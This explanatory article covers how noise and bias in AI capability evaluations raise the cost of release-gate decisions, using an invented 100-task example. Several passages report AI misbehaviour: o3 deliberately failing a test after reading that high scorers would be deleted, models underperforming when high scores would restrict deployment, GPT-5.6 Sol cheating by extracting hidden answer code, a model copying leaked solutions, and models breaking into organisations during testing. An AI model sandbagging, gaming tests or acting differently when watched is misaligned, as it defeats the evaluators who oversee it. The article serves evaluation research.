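# How Errors in AI Capability Evaluations Affect the Cost of Deployment Decisions

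## What a release gate decides and what a mistake costs

A release gate is a rule for deciding, based on an AI model's test results, whether to release the model, hold it back, or test it further. Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test each model before launch and have published policies that tie the results to what they do next. Regulators have begun to rely on the same results.

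Capability evaluations produce imperfect estimates of what a model can do. How much the errors matter depends on what people decide based on the estimates. A one-point error that leads to the public release of a dangerous model can do more harm than a ten-point error that changes no decision. Working out the cost of the errors therefore requires knowing both how far off the estimates tend to be and what each wrong decision costs.

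### From test results to a decision

A capability evaluation sets a model tasks under controlled conditions and scores the output. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to start from the decision that the evaluation is meant to inform. In its example, an official must allow or refuse the deployment of a system that might help software developers without security training attack the critical infrastructure where they work. Before turning to the test itself, the paper uses this concern to identify the ability to test, which is moving from one computer in a network to the others while running malicious code. It then suggests that this ability becomes dangerous when the code spreads and standard security software will probably not detect it.

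A decision usually needs a summary of the passes and failures from an evaluation. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, published by the AI security company Irregular, describes one way to produce it. Testers sort the tasks by difficulty, run each one several times, and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The curve typically starts near 100 percent and falls towards zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate the testers chose beforehand, such as 10 percent. Irregular concedes that this discards information but defends it on practical grounds. The share of all tasks passed is a cruder way to summarize the results.

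According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, analysts combine test results with expert judgment, and designated managers then make the go/no-go decision. Some companies keep those managers separate from the testers. Treating the release gate as a fixed rule is therefore a simplification, but mistakes can't be counted without it.

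### Product gates and dangerous-capability gates

At a product gate, the developer wants to know whether a system works well enough to ship, so a high score favours release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes such a gate for systems that look up documents and answer from them. Each metric has a mode that determines what happens when a case fails it. A failure on an "observe" metric is reported but doesn't affect the outcome, a failure on a "review" metric sends the case to a person, and a failure on a "block" metric stops the case. Some critical failures, such as leaking personal data, stop the case whatever the mode. If no failure stops the case or sends it to review, the outcome is "promote".

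*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes a gate for banks in which every metric has a minimum level for any use and a target level at which the bank may expand the use without extra controls. The business owner, the model owner and the risk function agree on both levels before seeing any results. They then compare the levels with the cautious end of the confidence interval, the range of values plausible given the data. If the interval includes both levels, the bank collects more samples before deciding.

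A dangerous-capability gate works the other way round, because it tests for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A high score calls for a hold or stronger safeguards, and a low score clears the model for release. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a new model that scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release. If such a comparison is inconclusive, developers test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to severe harm, or have novices attempt a simulated version of the threat with and without the model.

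Which errors are dangerous depends on the gate. Testers may underestimate a model's ability because they prompt it badly or because it refuses to answer. At a product gate the low score delays a useful product, but at a dangerous-capability gate it lets a hazardous model out. This is why elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability during testing, gets so much attention in hazard testing. Some developers keep versions of a model with weaker refusals for this purpose, since attackers can often get round the public version's refusals.

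A developer facing a worrying score may be able to make a graded choice, such as how strong to make the safeguards or how widely to offer access, rather than simply releasing or withholding the model. The Forum's examples include early access for trusted partners and low usage limits.

Release decisions also depend on things that a capability score does not cover. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that the company had to balance that against unauthorized behaviour.

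### True capability and the measured score

From here on, the argument uses an example with invented numbers. In it, a developer runs a hazardous-capability test of 100 tasks, and a model's score is the number of tasks it passes.

True capability is what the model can do under the conditions that matter for the decision. In the example, it is the number of tasks the model would pass on average if the test reproduced those conditions exactly. Evaluation error is the measured score minus the true capability, so a positive error makes the model look more capable than it is. The definition of true capability has to include the conditions because test results depend on more than the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate of harmful output in a test also depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the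 sampling, so a tester can change that rate without changing the model.

Part of the evaluation error is bias, which does not average out over more tests of the same kind. A typical example is the shortfall from weak elicitation. The rest is random noise, measured by its standard deviation, σ. The example starts with no bias and bell-curve noise with a σ of 5 points, so about two in three scores fall within 5 points of the truth. Chance alone would produce roughly this much noise, since the score of a model with an even chance of passing each of 100 independent tasks has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

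The threshold is the level of true capability at which the right decision changes. In this example it is 50, so the developer should hold any model above that level and release the others. The cut-off is the measured score above which the developer holds a model. The threshold depends on how dangerous the capability is, while the developer chooses the cut-off. With the threshold at 50, a cautious developer could set the cut-off at 45. The 5-point gap would be a safety margin to allow for evaluation error. The example begins without a margin, so its cut-off is also 50.

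The models that reach the gate have true capabilities spread evenly from 25 to 75, so the developer should hold half of them. This mix affects what share of the released models are unfit. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), an analysis of gates that require a model to pass some number of automated checks, warns that where good candidates are rare, even a small rate of false clearance can fill the released set with bad ones. For example, if 5 candidates in 100 are fit for release and the gate clears all of them, but also clears one unfit candidate in 20, almost half of the released models will be unfit.

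### Errors that cost nothing

Prediction error is the distance between the estimate and the truth. Decision loss, also called regret, is how much worse the decision taken is than the one that the developer would take with full knowledge. There are two ways to incur it. In a false release the developer releases a model that it would have held had it known the true capability, and in a false hold it holds a model that it would have released. With the cut-off and the threshold both at 50, the possible outcomes are these:

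| | Score of 50 or less: release | Score above 50: hold |
|---|---|---|
| **True capability of 50 or less** | Right release, no decision loss | False hold |
| **True capability above 50** | False release | Right hold, no decision loss |

If a model with a true capability of 30 scores 42, the estimate is 12 points too high, more than twice the standard deviation. The developer still releases the model, as it would have with perfect information, so the error causes no loss. If a model with a true capability of 49 scores 51, the estimate is only 2 points too high, but the developer holds a model that it should have released.

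Developers already reason this way when they decide which models to test in depth. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model far below any level of concern may improve modestly without triggering an in-depth assessment, because even a large measurement error would not bring it near the threshold. A small benchmark gain may matter a good deal for a model close to the threshold.

Researchers in other fields have also assigned costs to errors based on the decisions they affect. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) does this for materials and toxicity data. Across 15 public prediction models, acting on the majority of the local benchmark evidence led to the wrong decision about a material's band gap, an electronic property, for 20.3 percent of candidates. The study also calculated when another measurement of each ambiguous candidate is worthwhile. In the materials data, the measurement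 must cost less than 20.7 percent of the cost of a false deployment decision, and in the toxicity data, less than 1.18 percent. These thresholds can't be calculated from prediction accuracy alone because they depend on the cost of a mistake.

### What mistakes cost in practice

Estimates of what each mistake costs are hard to find for AI releases. Gekker and colleagues describe the harms in general terms: an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with grave risks, and one that is too strict can lead to needless limits that deprive people of a model's benefits. They add that excessive strictness may make people distrust the evaluation when a real risk does appear. Lost trust therefore belongs under both kinds of mistake, though it is usually counted under false releases, where customers and regulators turn against a developer that released something harmful.

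Harm is the largest part of the cost of a false release and the hardest to estimate. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026, including break-ins by Anthropic's Claude at three organizations, by Google's Gemini at three companies and by Meta's Muse at one. All of these break-ins happened during testing, so a gate on public release would not have prevented them, and none of the listed incidents is a recall of a released model. The incidents are evidence that capable models can do real damage, but they are of little use for estimating the cost of a false release.

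How much a developer can fix by recalling a model depends on how it released the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, but one that has published the model for download cannot call the copies back. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that being able to change a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that build up gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

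The public record contains more about holds, because developers announce them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improved, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

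Part of the cost of holding a release is lost revenue, since AI models age fast. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which draws on the company's prospectus, reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-week hold would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month period. The revenue loss is probably smaller than that fraction, because many customers will keep paying for the older model, though some may go to a rival. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called a six-week delay in training the next model "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That delay was to training, but a developer that holds a release also loses ground to competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, from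 a sceptical commentator's blog, relays an earlier statement by Amodei that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months.

A developer also keeps paying wages and rent during a hold. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business performs. But staff and machines can do other work during the hold. Business Today reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 employees to security, alignment and monitoring. The cost of the delay is then the value of the work they would otherwise have done, minus the value of what they do instead.

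Most of these figures and judgments come from Anthropic itself. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check when Anthropic had originally planned to begin the training it delayed. The company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect a heavy loss. However, an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that same day, which obliged some funds to buy it.

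The costs of Anthropic's pause don't make it a false hold. Even a right hold costs revenue, but its decision loss is zero because full knowledge would have led to the same choice. Finding out whether a hold was false requires knowing what would have happened after a release, which the hold prevents anyone from observing. Harm from a false release may be discovered, so a developer that learns only from the mistakes it can see will tend to undercount its false holds.

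### The price of a mistake in the running example

The example replaces these complicated costs with two simple, invented rules. Under proportional cost, a mistake costs 1 million dollars for each point between the model's true capability and the threshold of 50. Under fixed cost, every mistake costs 50 million dollars, regardless of that distance. Releasing a model with a true capability of 53 would therefore cost 3 million dollars under proportional cost and 50 million under fixed cost.

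A proportional cost suits a danger that grows gradually. If the threshold is 50, a model scoring 51 is barely more hazardous than one scoring 49, so mistaking one for the other does little damage, while releasing a model that scores 70 does a lot. The same reasoning applies to false holds, because a model's benefits outweigh its risks more clearly the farther it is below the threshold. A fixed cost suits cases where the consequences jump at the threshold, such as a legal penalty that applies in full once a model exceeds a stated level.

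Both rules penalize a false release and a false hold equally at the same distance. Developers seldom consider the two errors equally bad. The Frontier Model Forum reports that they may deliberately send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an extra test. Unequal penalties are a reason to move the cut-off, so the example leaves them out until it reaches the choice of cut-off.

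No model in the example lies more than 25 points from the threshold, so a mistake never costs more than 25 million dollars under proportional cost and always costs at least twice as much under fixed cost. Any difference between the two totals would therefore mostly reflect the prices chosen. It is more informative to compare the two loss curves, which plot expected decision loss against the size of the evaluation error.

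## Measuring how wrong a capability estimate may be

A loss curve is useful only to a developer that knows roughly how large its evaluation error is. Nobody can observe true capability directly, so the developer has to estimate the error from each source separately. It also has to distinguish noise from bias, because running more tasks reduces only the noise.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, treat a model's score as the sum of its true score, systematic shifts and random error. The shifts come from the phrasing of the questions, the surrounding context, and settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people, includes random error but not systematic shifts. Jo and Wilson argue that the theory therefore fits AI models badly, because superficial changes to a question can shift their performance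 systematically.

### Sampling noise

Suppose a model passes each task with probability p, independently of the others. Each result is a 1 or a 0, with variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add, so the number of passes in n tasks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a pass rate divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the standard deviation of the estimate:

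SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a pass rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 points with 100 tasks, as in the running example, and 2.5 points with 400, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a score of 50 percent on 100 tasks is compatible with a true pass rate from about 40 to 60 percent. Sampling noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

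*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a test score into two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from the model's inconsistency on each task. Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces only the second part. In the paper's example, where all levels of difficulty are equally common, the choice of tasks accounts for a third of the variance. On a 100-task test, four attempts at each task would then lower the standard error from 5 points to 3.5, and no number of repeats would lower it below 2.9.

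Rerunning a whole test measures only part of the sampling error. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday computer tasks, ran its tasks three times and found that the pass rate had a median standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. A developer that treated such a figure as the full sampling error would ignore the error that comes from which tasks happened to be chosen for the test.

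The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in many languages, and a model that misreads the passage may miss several questions at once. Miller's correction takes each ordered pair of tasks in a group, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds the sum of these products, divided by n², to the squared standard error. If every group has m tasks and any two tasks in a group have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 100 tasks in 20 groups of five, with a ρ of 0.25, the standard error is 7.1 points instead of 5. On three real tests, Miller found corrected standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times the uncorrected ones. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, warns that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than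 the reported gap between two models.

### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends on the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers give it. If attackers will have better prompts and tools or more attempts, the score underestimates the model's true capability, a negative bias caused by weak elicitation.

Much of the shortfall can come from the harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools, manages what it sees and determines when to retry. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model was tested in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs and changes to real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of tasks in a standardized harness and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. On an older test, SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed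 GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. On a leaderboard that uses a small version of the same test, one model's score varied by nearly 48 points between harnesses.

Collections of striking cases overstate the typical gap between a model's scores in different harnesses. *ShellBench* ran eleven models in each of five harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 6.2 points, or 9.9 among the five highest-scoring models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for models with downloadable weights, the harness changed the cost of a run more than its accuracy.

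Some of the measured gap is also noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o passed four fewer of 15 tasks after a change of harness, but rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed shifted its score by two tasks. The paper therefore presents its harness gaps as estimates and does not test them for significance.

A capability estimate also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Agents in *ShellBench* passed 44.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt, 61.2 percent at least once in three attempts, and 28.2 percent on all three. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success, so if that attacker gets three attempts, the single-attempt score is almost 17 points too low. The score is too high for an attacker who must succeed every time.

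To estimate the shortfall, a developer can have a second team put much more effort into a subset of the tasks, using better tools or fine-tuning (further training on similar tasks). If the model passes 40 percent of the subset with the usual set-up and 46 percent with the stronger one, the bias is about −6 points. The true shortfall may be larger, because a third team might do better still. Having both teams attempt the same tasks largely cancels out differences in difficulty. Miller recommends the same pairing when comparing models.

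### Models that recognise a test

A model may also score low because it recognises it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment.

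Current models are fairly good at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. It measured their accuracy by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Elicitation mattered here too, since using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered scores by up to 0.08.

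It is less clear whether models' results on ordinary tests change when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias in their answers. That experiment concerned behaviour, though, and a model may behave better in a test without hiding any ability. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

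Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to estimate the bias. O'Brien reports that in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations correctly 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished tests from real use, but this signal barely correlated with what the models wrote. Direct auditing has not worked well either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify which of five models their makers had trained to underperform, and misclassified three of them even when it could train the models.

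A developer can at least run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the scores. A difference in scores is a rough estimate of the bias from the model recognising a test. Similar scores are only weak evidence that there is no such bias, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

### Scoring rules and faulty tasks

The rules for counting a success can affect a capability estimate more than the model's behavior does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarizes ability on software tasks as a time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon does not measure how long the model runs.

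When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
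| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each confidence interval accounts for noise under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule. The 270-hour result is far outside the interval around 11.3 hours, so a reader who saw only the standard result would badly underestimate the uncertainty. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Which rule comes closest to true capability depends on the decision being made. A pass obtained by cheating is weak evidence that a model can carry out long software projects, though it may be good evidence that the model can break into systems.

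METR considered none of the three figures robust. This large measurement error did not change its conclusion that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because METR based that conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

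Faulty tasks can make a score too high or too low. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4 percent of the test, while experienced engineers put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the test.

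In some of these broken tasks, correct solutions fail because the hidden checks require details missing from the instructions. In others, the checks cover so little that incomplete solutions pass. If 30 percent of tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70 percent, but the best model scored 80.3 percent. Models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, so a developer can't correct a score just by dividing it by the share of sound tasks.

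Dan and colleagues reviewed the whole test and repaired or removed 480 tasks. They classified 403 of these as having defects that make correct solutions fail, and 56 as having defects that make a task too easy. This suggests a negative bias, but its size in points can't be calculated from the number of defects, since many of them may never have changed a result.

Leaked answers, by contrast, make capability estimates too high. One leading model copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those tasks still passed once the researchers blocked access. The 114 lost passes amount to almost 16 points. Models can also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had already abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

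Rerunning a test after fixing a flaw in it helps separate bias from noise. Dan and colleagues describe another revision of SWE-bench Pro in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the leaks probably caused most of the 186. Using automated judges to grade a model's answers can also add bias.

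### From test score to real harm

Even a test scored without error may measure the wrong thing. Testers can't ask people to build a biological weapon, so they use safer tasks that resemble parts of the process. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift, which is how well people perform with the model divided by how well they perform with ordinary tools such as web search. An uplift of 1 means the model makes no difference.

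The largest public trial of this kind in biology is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Pooling all five tasks gave an estimated uplift factor of about 1.4 on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

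This interval includes both a modest hindrance and a more than twofold improvement. Too few people finished for the trial to give a more precise estimate. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues would require at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety. They also object to treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety, and would have developers check instead whether the plausible range lies within limits set beforehand. Their example of a worrying uplift is a factor of 5. The pooled estimate makes an uplift that large unlikely for an average task, but the same data could not show that a model stays below a limit of 2.

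The trial used models from a generation that outperformed experts on some written biology tests, so written tests probably overstate capability for novices at a laboratory bench, which is a positive bias. The bias may be smaller or negative for other users. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers about cloning DNA, and 40 percent of those with AI access never uploaded an image for analysis. More skilled people might get more out of the same models, and newer models may take less skill to use. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

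### Forecasts recorded before the test

A developer that skips an in-depth test because it expects a low score is relying on a forecast. It can check the accuracy of such forecasts by recording them before the tests it does run. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes a procedure for regulators. The developer submits its initial results, and the regulator prepares and describes a new set of tests. The developer predicts the outcomes without access to the model. Someone then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer doesn't understand how its results carry over to new conditions, and the regulator has grounds to ask for more testing.

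The biology trial shows how large the errors can be. Before it, a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12.0 percent of the internet group and 27.0 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The panel was 5 points too high for the internet group and 22 too high for the AI group, so it overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help. Sampling noise in the AI group's result was only about 2.5 points, far too little to explain the 22-point error.

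A developer with a series of numerical forecasts can separate bias from noise. The forecasters' bias is the average of forecast minus result, and the noise is the spread around that average. Some of the spread comes from measurement error in the tests. If the spread has a standard deviation of 7 points and each test has a standard error of 5, the forecasts account for a variance of 49 − 25 = 24, or a standard deviation of about 5.

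A regulator could penalize underestimates of a dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates. Chan warns that this may encourage developers to guess high, so he suggests also grading the reasoning or penalizing consistent overestimates. He is unsure whether forecasting test results is worth the effort when a developer could run more tests instead. Forecasts of test results also can't reveal an error in the test itself. If weak elicitation lowers every score by 6 points, forecasters will learn to predict the lower scores.

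### An error budget

An error budget lists the sources of error with an estimated size for each. In the running example, suppose that the 100 tasks form 20 groups of five with a correlation of 0.25 within groups, which doubles the sampling variance from 25 to 50. Suppose also that repeated runs show that rewording the general instructions adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, and changing the graders adds 2. If these sources are independent, their variances add:

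| Source of noise | Standard deviation (points) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, if all tasks were independent | 5.0 | 25 |
| Extra noise from related tasks | 5.0 | 25 |
| Wording of the instructions | 3.0 | 9 |
| Graders | 2.0 | 4 |
| **Total noise** | **7.9** | **63** |

The example's original σ of 5 covered only the first row. Adding the standard deviations would give 15 points, which is too high because independent errors partly cancel. The largest items account for most of the total, so eliminating grader noise would lower σ only from 7.9 to 7.7.

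Bias goes in a separate account, with a sign and a range for each item. The ranges here are as invented as the rest of the example. In practice they would come from stronger elicitation, audits of the tasks and trials with people:

| Source of bias | Best estimate (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation, including recognition of the test | −6 | −10 to −2 |
| Tasks that reject correct solutions | −3 | −5 to −1 |
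| Leaked answers | +1 | 0 to +3 |
| Difference between the test and real use | 0 | −4 to +4 |
| **Total bias** | **−8** | **−19 to +4** |

The total range assumes that every item is at its worst in the same direction, which is pessimistic unless the items have a common cause. The cut-off is 50, so the developer would release a model with a raw score of 44. Subtracting a bias of −8 gives a corrected estimate of 52, at which the developer would hold the model. Across the full range of bias, the corrected estimate runs from 40 to 63, before allowing for noise. A test with 400 tasks in 80 groups would cut σ to about 5 points, but the bias would still be −8.

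## How loss grows with error at a release threshold

A developer that has estimated its evaluation error can calculate the expected loss from that error. The calculation below starts with noise alone, then adds bias. The developer takes every score at face value, so it keeps the cut-off at the threshold of 50. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, call this plug-in prediction and note that it is common in medicine. One American guideline, for example, recommends considering preventive drugs for women whose predicted risk of invasive breast cancer over the next five years exceeds 1.66 percent. For such rules, expected regret is the probability of a wrong decision multiplied by the loss from that decision.

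### The loss curve for one model

Suppose a model has a true capability of 55. The developer should hold it, and will release it by mistake only if noise lowers the score by at least 5 points. For any model, let d be the distance of its true capability from the threshold. A wrong decision then requires noise larger than |d| in the direction of the threshold, and with bell-curve noise the chance of that is

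P(wrong decision) = Φ(−|d|/σ)

The symbol Φ, a capital phi, stands for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, counted in standard deviations from the mean. Φ(0) is one half, Φ(−1) is about 16 percent and Φ(−2) is about 2 percent. With a σ of 5, the model at 55 is one standard deviation from the threshold, so the developer has a 16 percent chance of releasing it. Under fixed cost a mistake costs 50 million dollars, which makes the expected loss 7.9 million. Under proportional cost the same mistake costs 5 million, and the expected loss is 0.8 million. Other amounts of noise give these results for the same model:

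| Noise σ (points) | Chance of false release | Expected loss, fixed cost ($ million) | Expected loss, proportional cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 30.9% | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 40.1% | 20.1 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 25 | 2.5 |

The loss curve is almost flat while the noise is small compared with the model's distance from the threshold, then climbs steeply. It is steepest at a σ of about 3.5, the distance divided by √2, where each extra point of noise adds about 2.9 million dollars under fixed cost. It then levels off towards 25 million dollars, because a score that is all noise leads to the wrong decision half the time.

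The benefit of a better test therefore depends on how good the test already is. For this model, cutting σ from 20 to 10 saves 4.7 million dollars and cutting it from 5 to 2 saves 7.6 million, but cutting it from 2 to 1 saves only 0.3 million. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, describe a case on the flat part of such a curve. In a simulated coding task, they had a language model estimate the relevant probabilities and then calculated the best decisions from its estimates. These decisions were as good as those calculated from the true probabilities, so any errors in the estimates caused no loss.

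The chance of a wrong decision depends only on the ratio of the model's distance from the threshold to the noise, σ. With a threshold of 50, a model at 60 with a σ of 10 is as likely to get the wrong decision as a model at 55 with a σ of 5. A model at 51 is so close to the threshold that the chance is 42 percent even with a σ of 5.

Dominitz and Manski judge a decision rule by its maximum regret, the largest expected loss it could produce in any possible state of the world. In the running example, the worst case under proportional cost is a model about 0.75σ from the threshold, with an expected loss of 0.17σ million dollars, or 0.85 million when σ is 5. Halving the noise halves this loss. Under fixed cost, the worst case is a model just beside the threshold, with an expected loss of almost 25 million dollars. A more precise test makes such models rarer but does not reduce the expected loss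 from each one.

### The average over all models

A developer does not know a model's true capability, so it cannot tell which of these curves applies, but it can average over the models that reach the gate. Laboratories that check products against legal limits similarly distinguish the specific risk of a wrong decision about one item from the global risk across all items. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021) covers both in an annex.

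The average is easiest to work out one error at a time. Suppose every score is 4 points too high. The developer then wrongly holds the models with true capabilities between 46 and 50 and decides correctly on the rest. The example's models are spread evenly from 25 to 75, so each one-point interval contains 2 percent of them, a density f of 0.02 per point. The developer therefore wrongly holds 8 percent of the models. If every score were 4 points too low, the developer would wrongly release the 8 percent between 50 and 54. In general, an error of e points leads to wrong decisions on a share f|e| of the models.

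Under fixed cost, the average loss is this share multiplied by the cost of a mistake, C. The average size of a bell-curve error is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so

Average loss under fixed cost ≈ 0.8fσC

If C is $50 million, this comes to $4 million per model when σ is 5 and $8 million when σ is 10.

Under proportional cost, the distance of the misjudged models also matters. They lie between 0 and |e| points from the threshold, so their average distance is |e|/2. If a mistake costs c per point, the average loss for an error of e is f|e| × c|e|/2, or cfe²/2. The average of e² is σ² when there is no bias, which gives

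Average loss under proportional cost ≈ cfσ²/2

If c is $1 million, the result is $0.25 million per model when σ is 5 and $1 million per model when σ is 10.

Doubling the noise thus doubles the loss under fixed cost and quadruples it under proportional cost. In both cases the developer misjudges 16 percent of models instead of 8. Under proportional cost, each mistake also costs twice as much on average, because the typical misjudged model is 6.3 points from the threshold instead of 3.1. The total noise in the error budget was 7.9 points rather than 5, which raises the loss from 4 million to 6.3 million dollars under fixed cost and from 0.25 million to 0.63 million under proportional cost.

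Averaging also changes the start of the loss curve. Under fixed cost, the curve has no flat part, because some models always lie close enough to the threshold for a tiny error to matter. Under proportional cost, it starts flat and steepens, because a tiny error affects few models and adds little cost for each. Both formulas slightly overstate the loss when errors are large enough to reach the ends of the range at 25 and 75, by about 2 percent or less at a σ of 10. With unlimited noise, the average loss would level off at 25 million under fixed cost and 6.25 million under proportional cost.

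Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Filtered ANN as a Phase Transition*, measured a similar pattern in database search. The task is to find the items most similar to a given one among those that pass a filter, such as shoes under 100 dollars. A system can filter first, which works best when few items pass, or search first, which works best when many do. It has to estimate the share that passes, and a wrong estimate may lead it to choose the worse method and miss some of the best matches. The loss was about 290 times as large near the point where the better method changes as it was elsewhere. Both the width of this high-loss region and the largest loss within it grew in proportion to the error in the estimate, so the average loss grows with the square of that error.

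The study is weaker evidence than the close fit suggests. The study acknowledges that a rule for switching methods at a fixed point can only go wrong near that point, so the losses occur there partly by definition.

### The effect of bias

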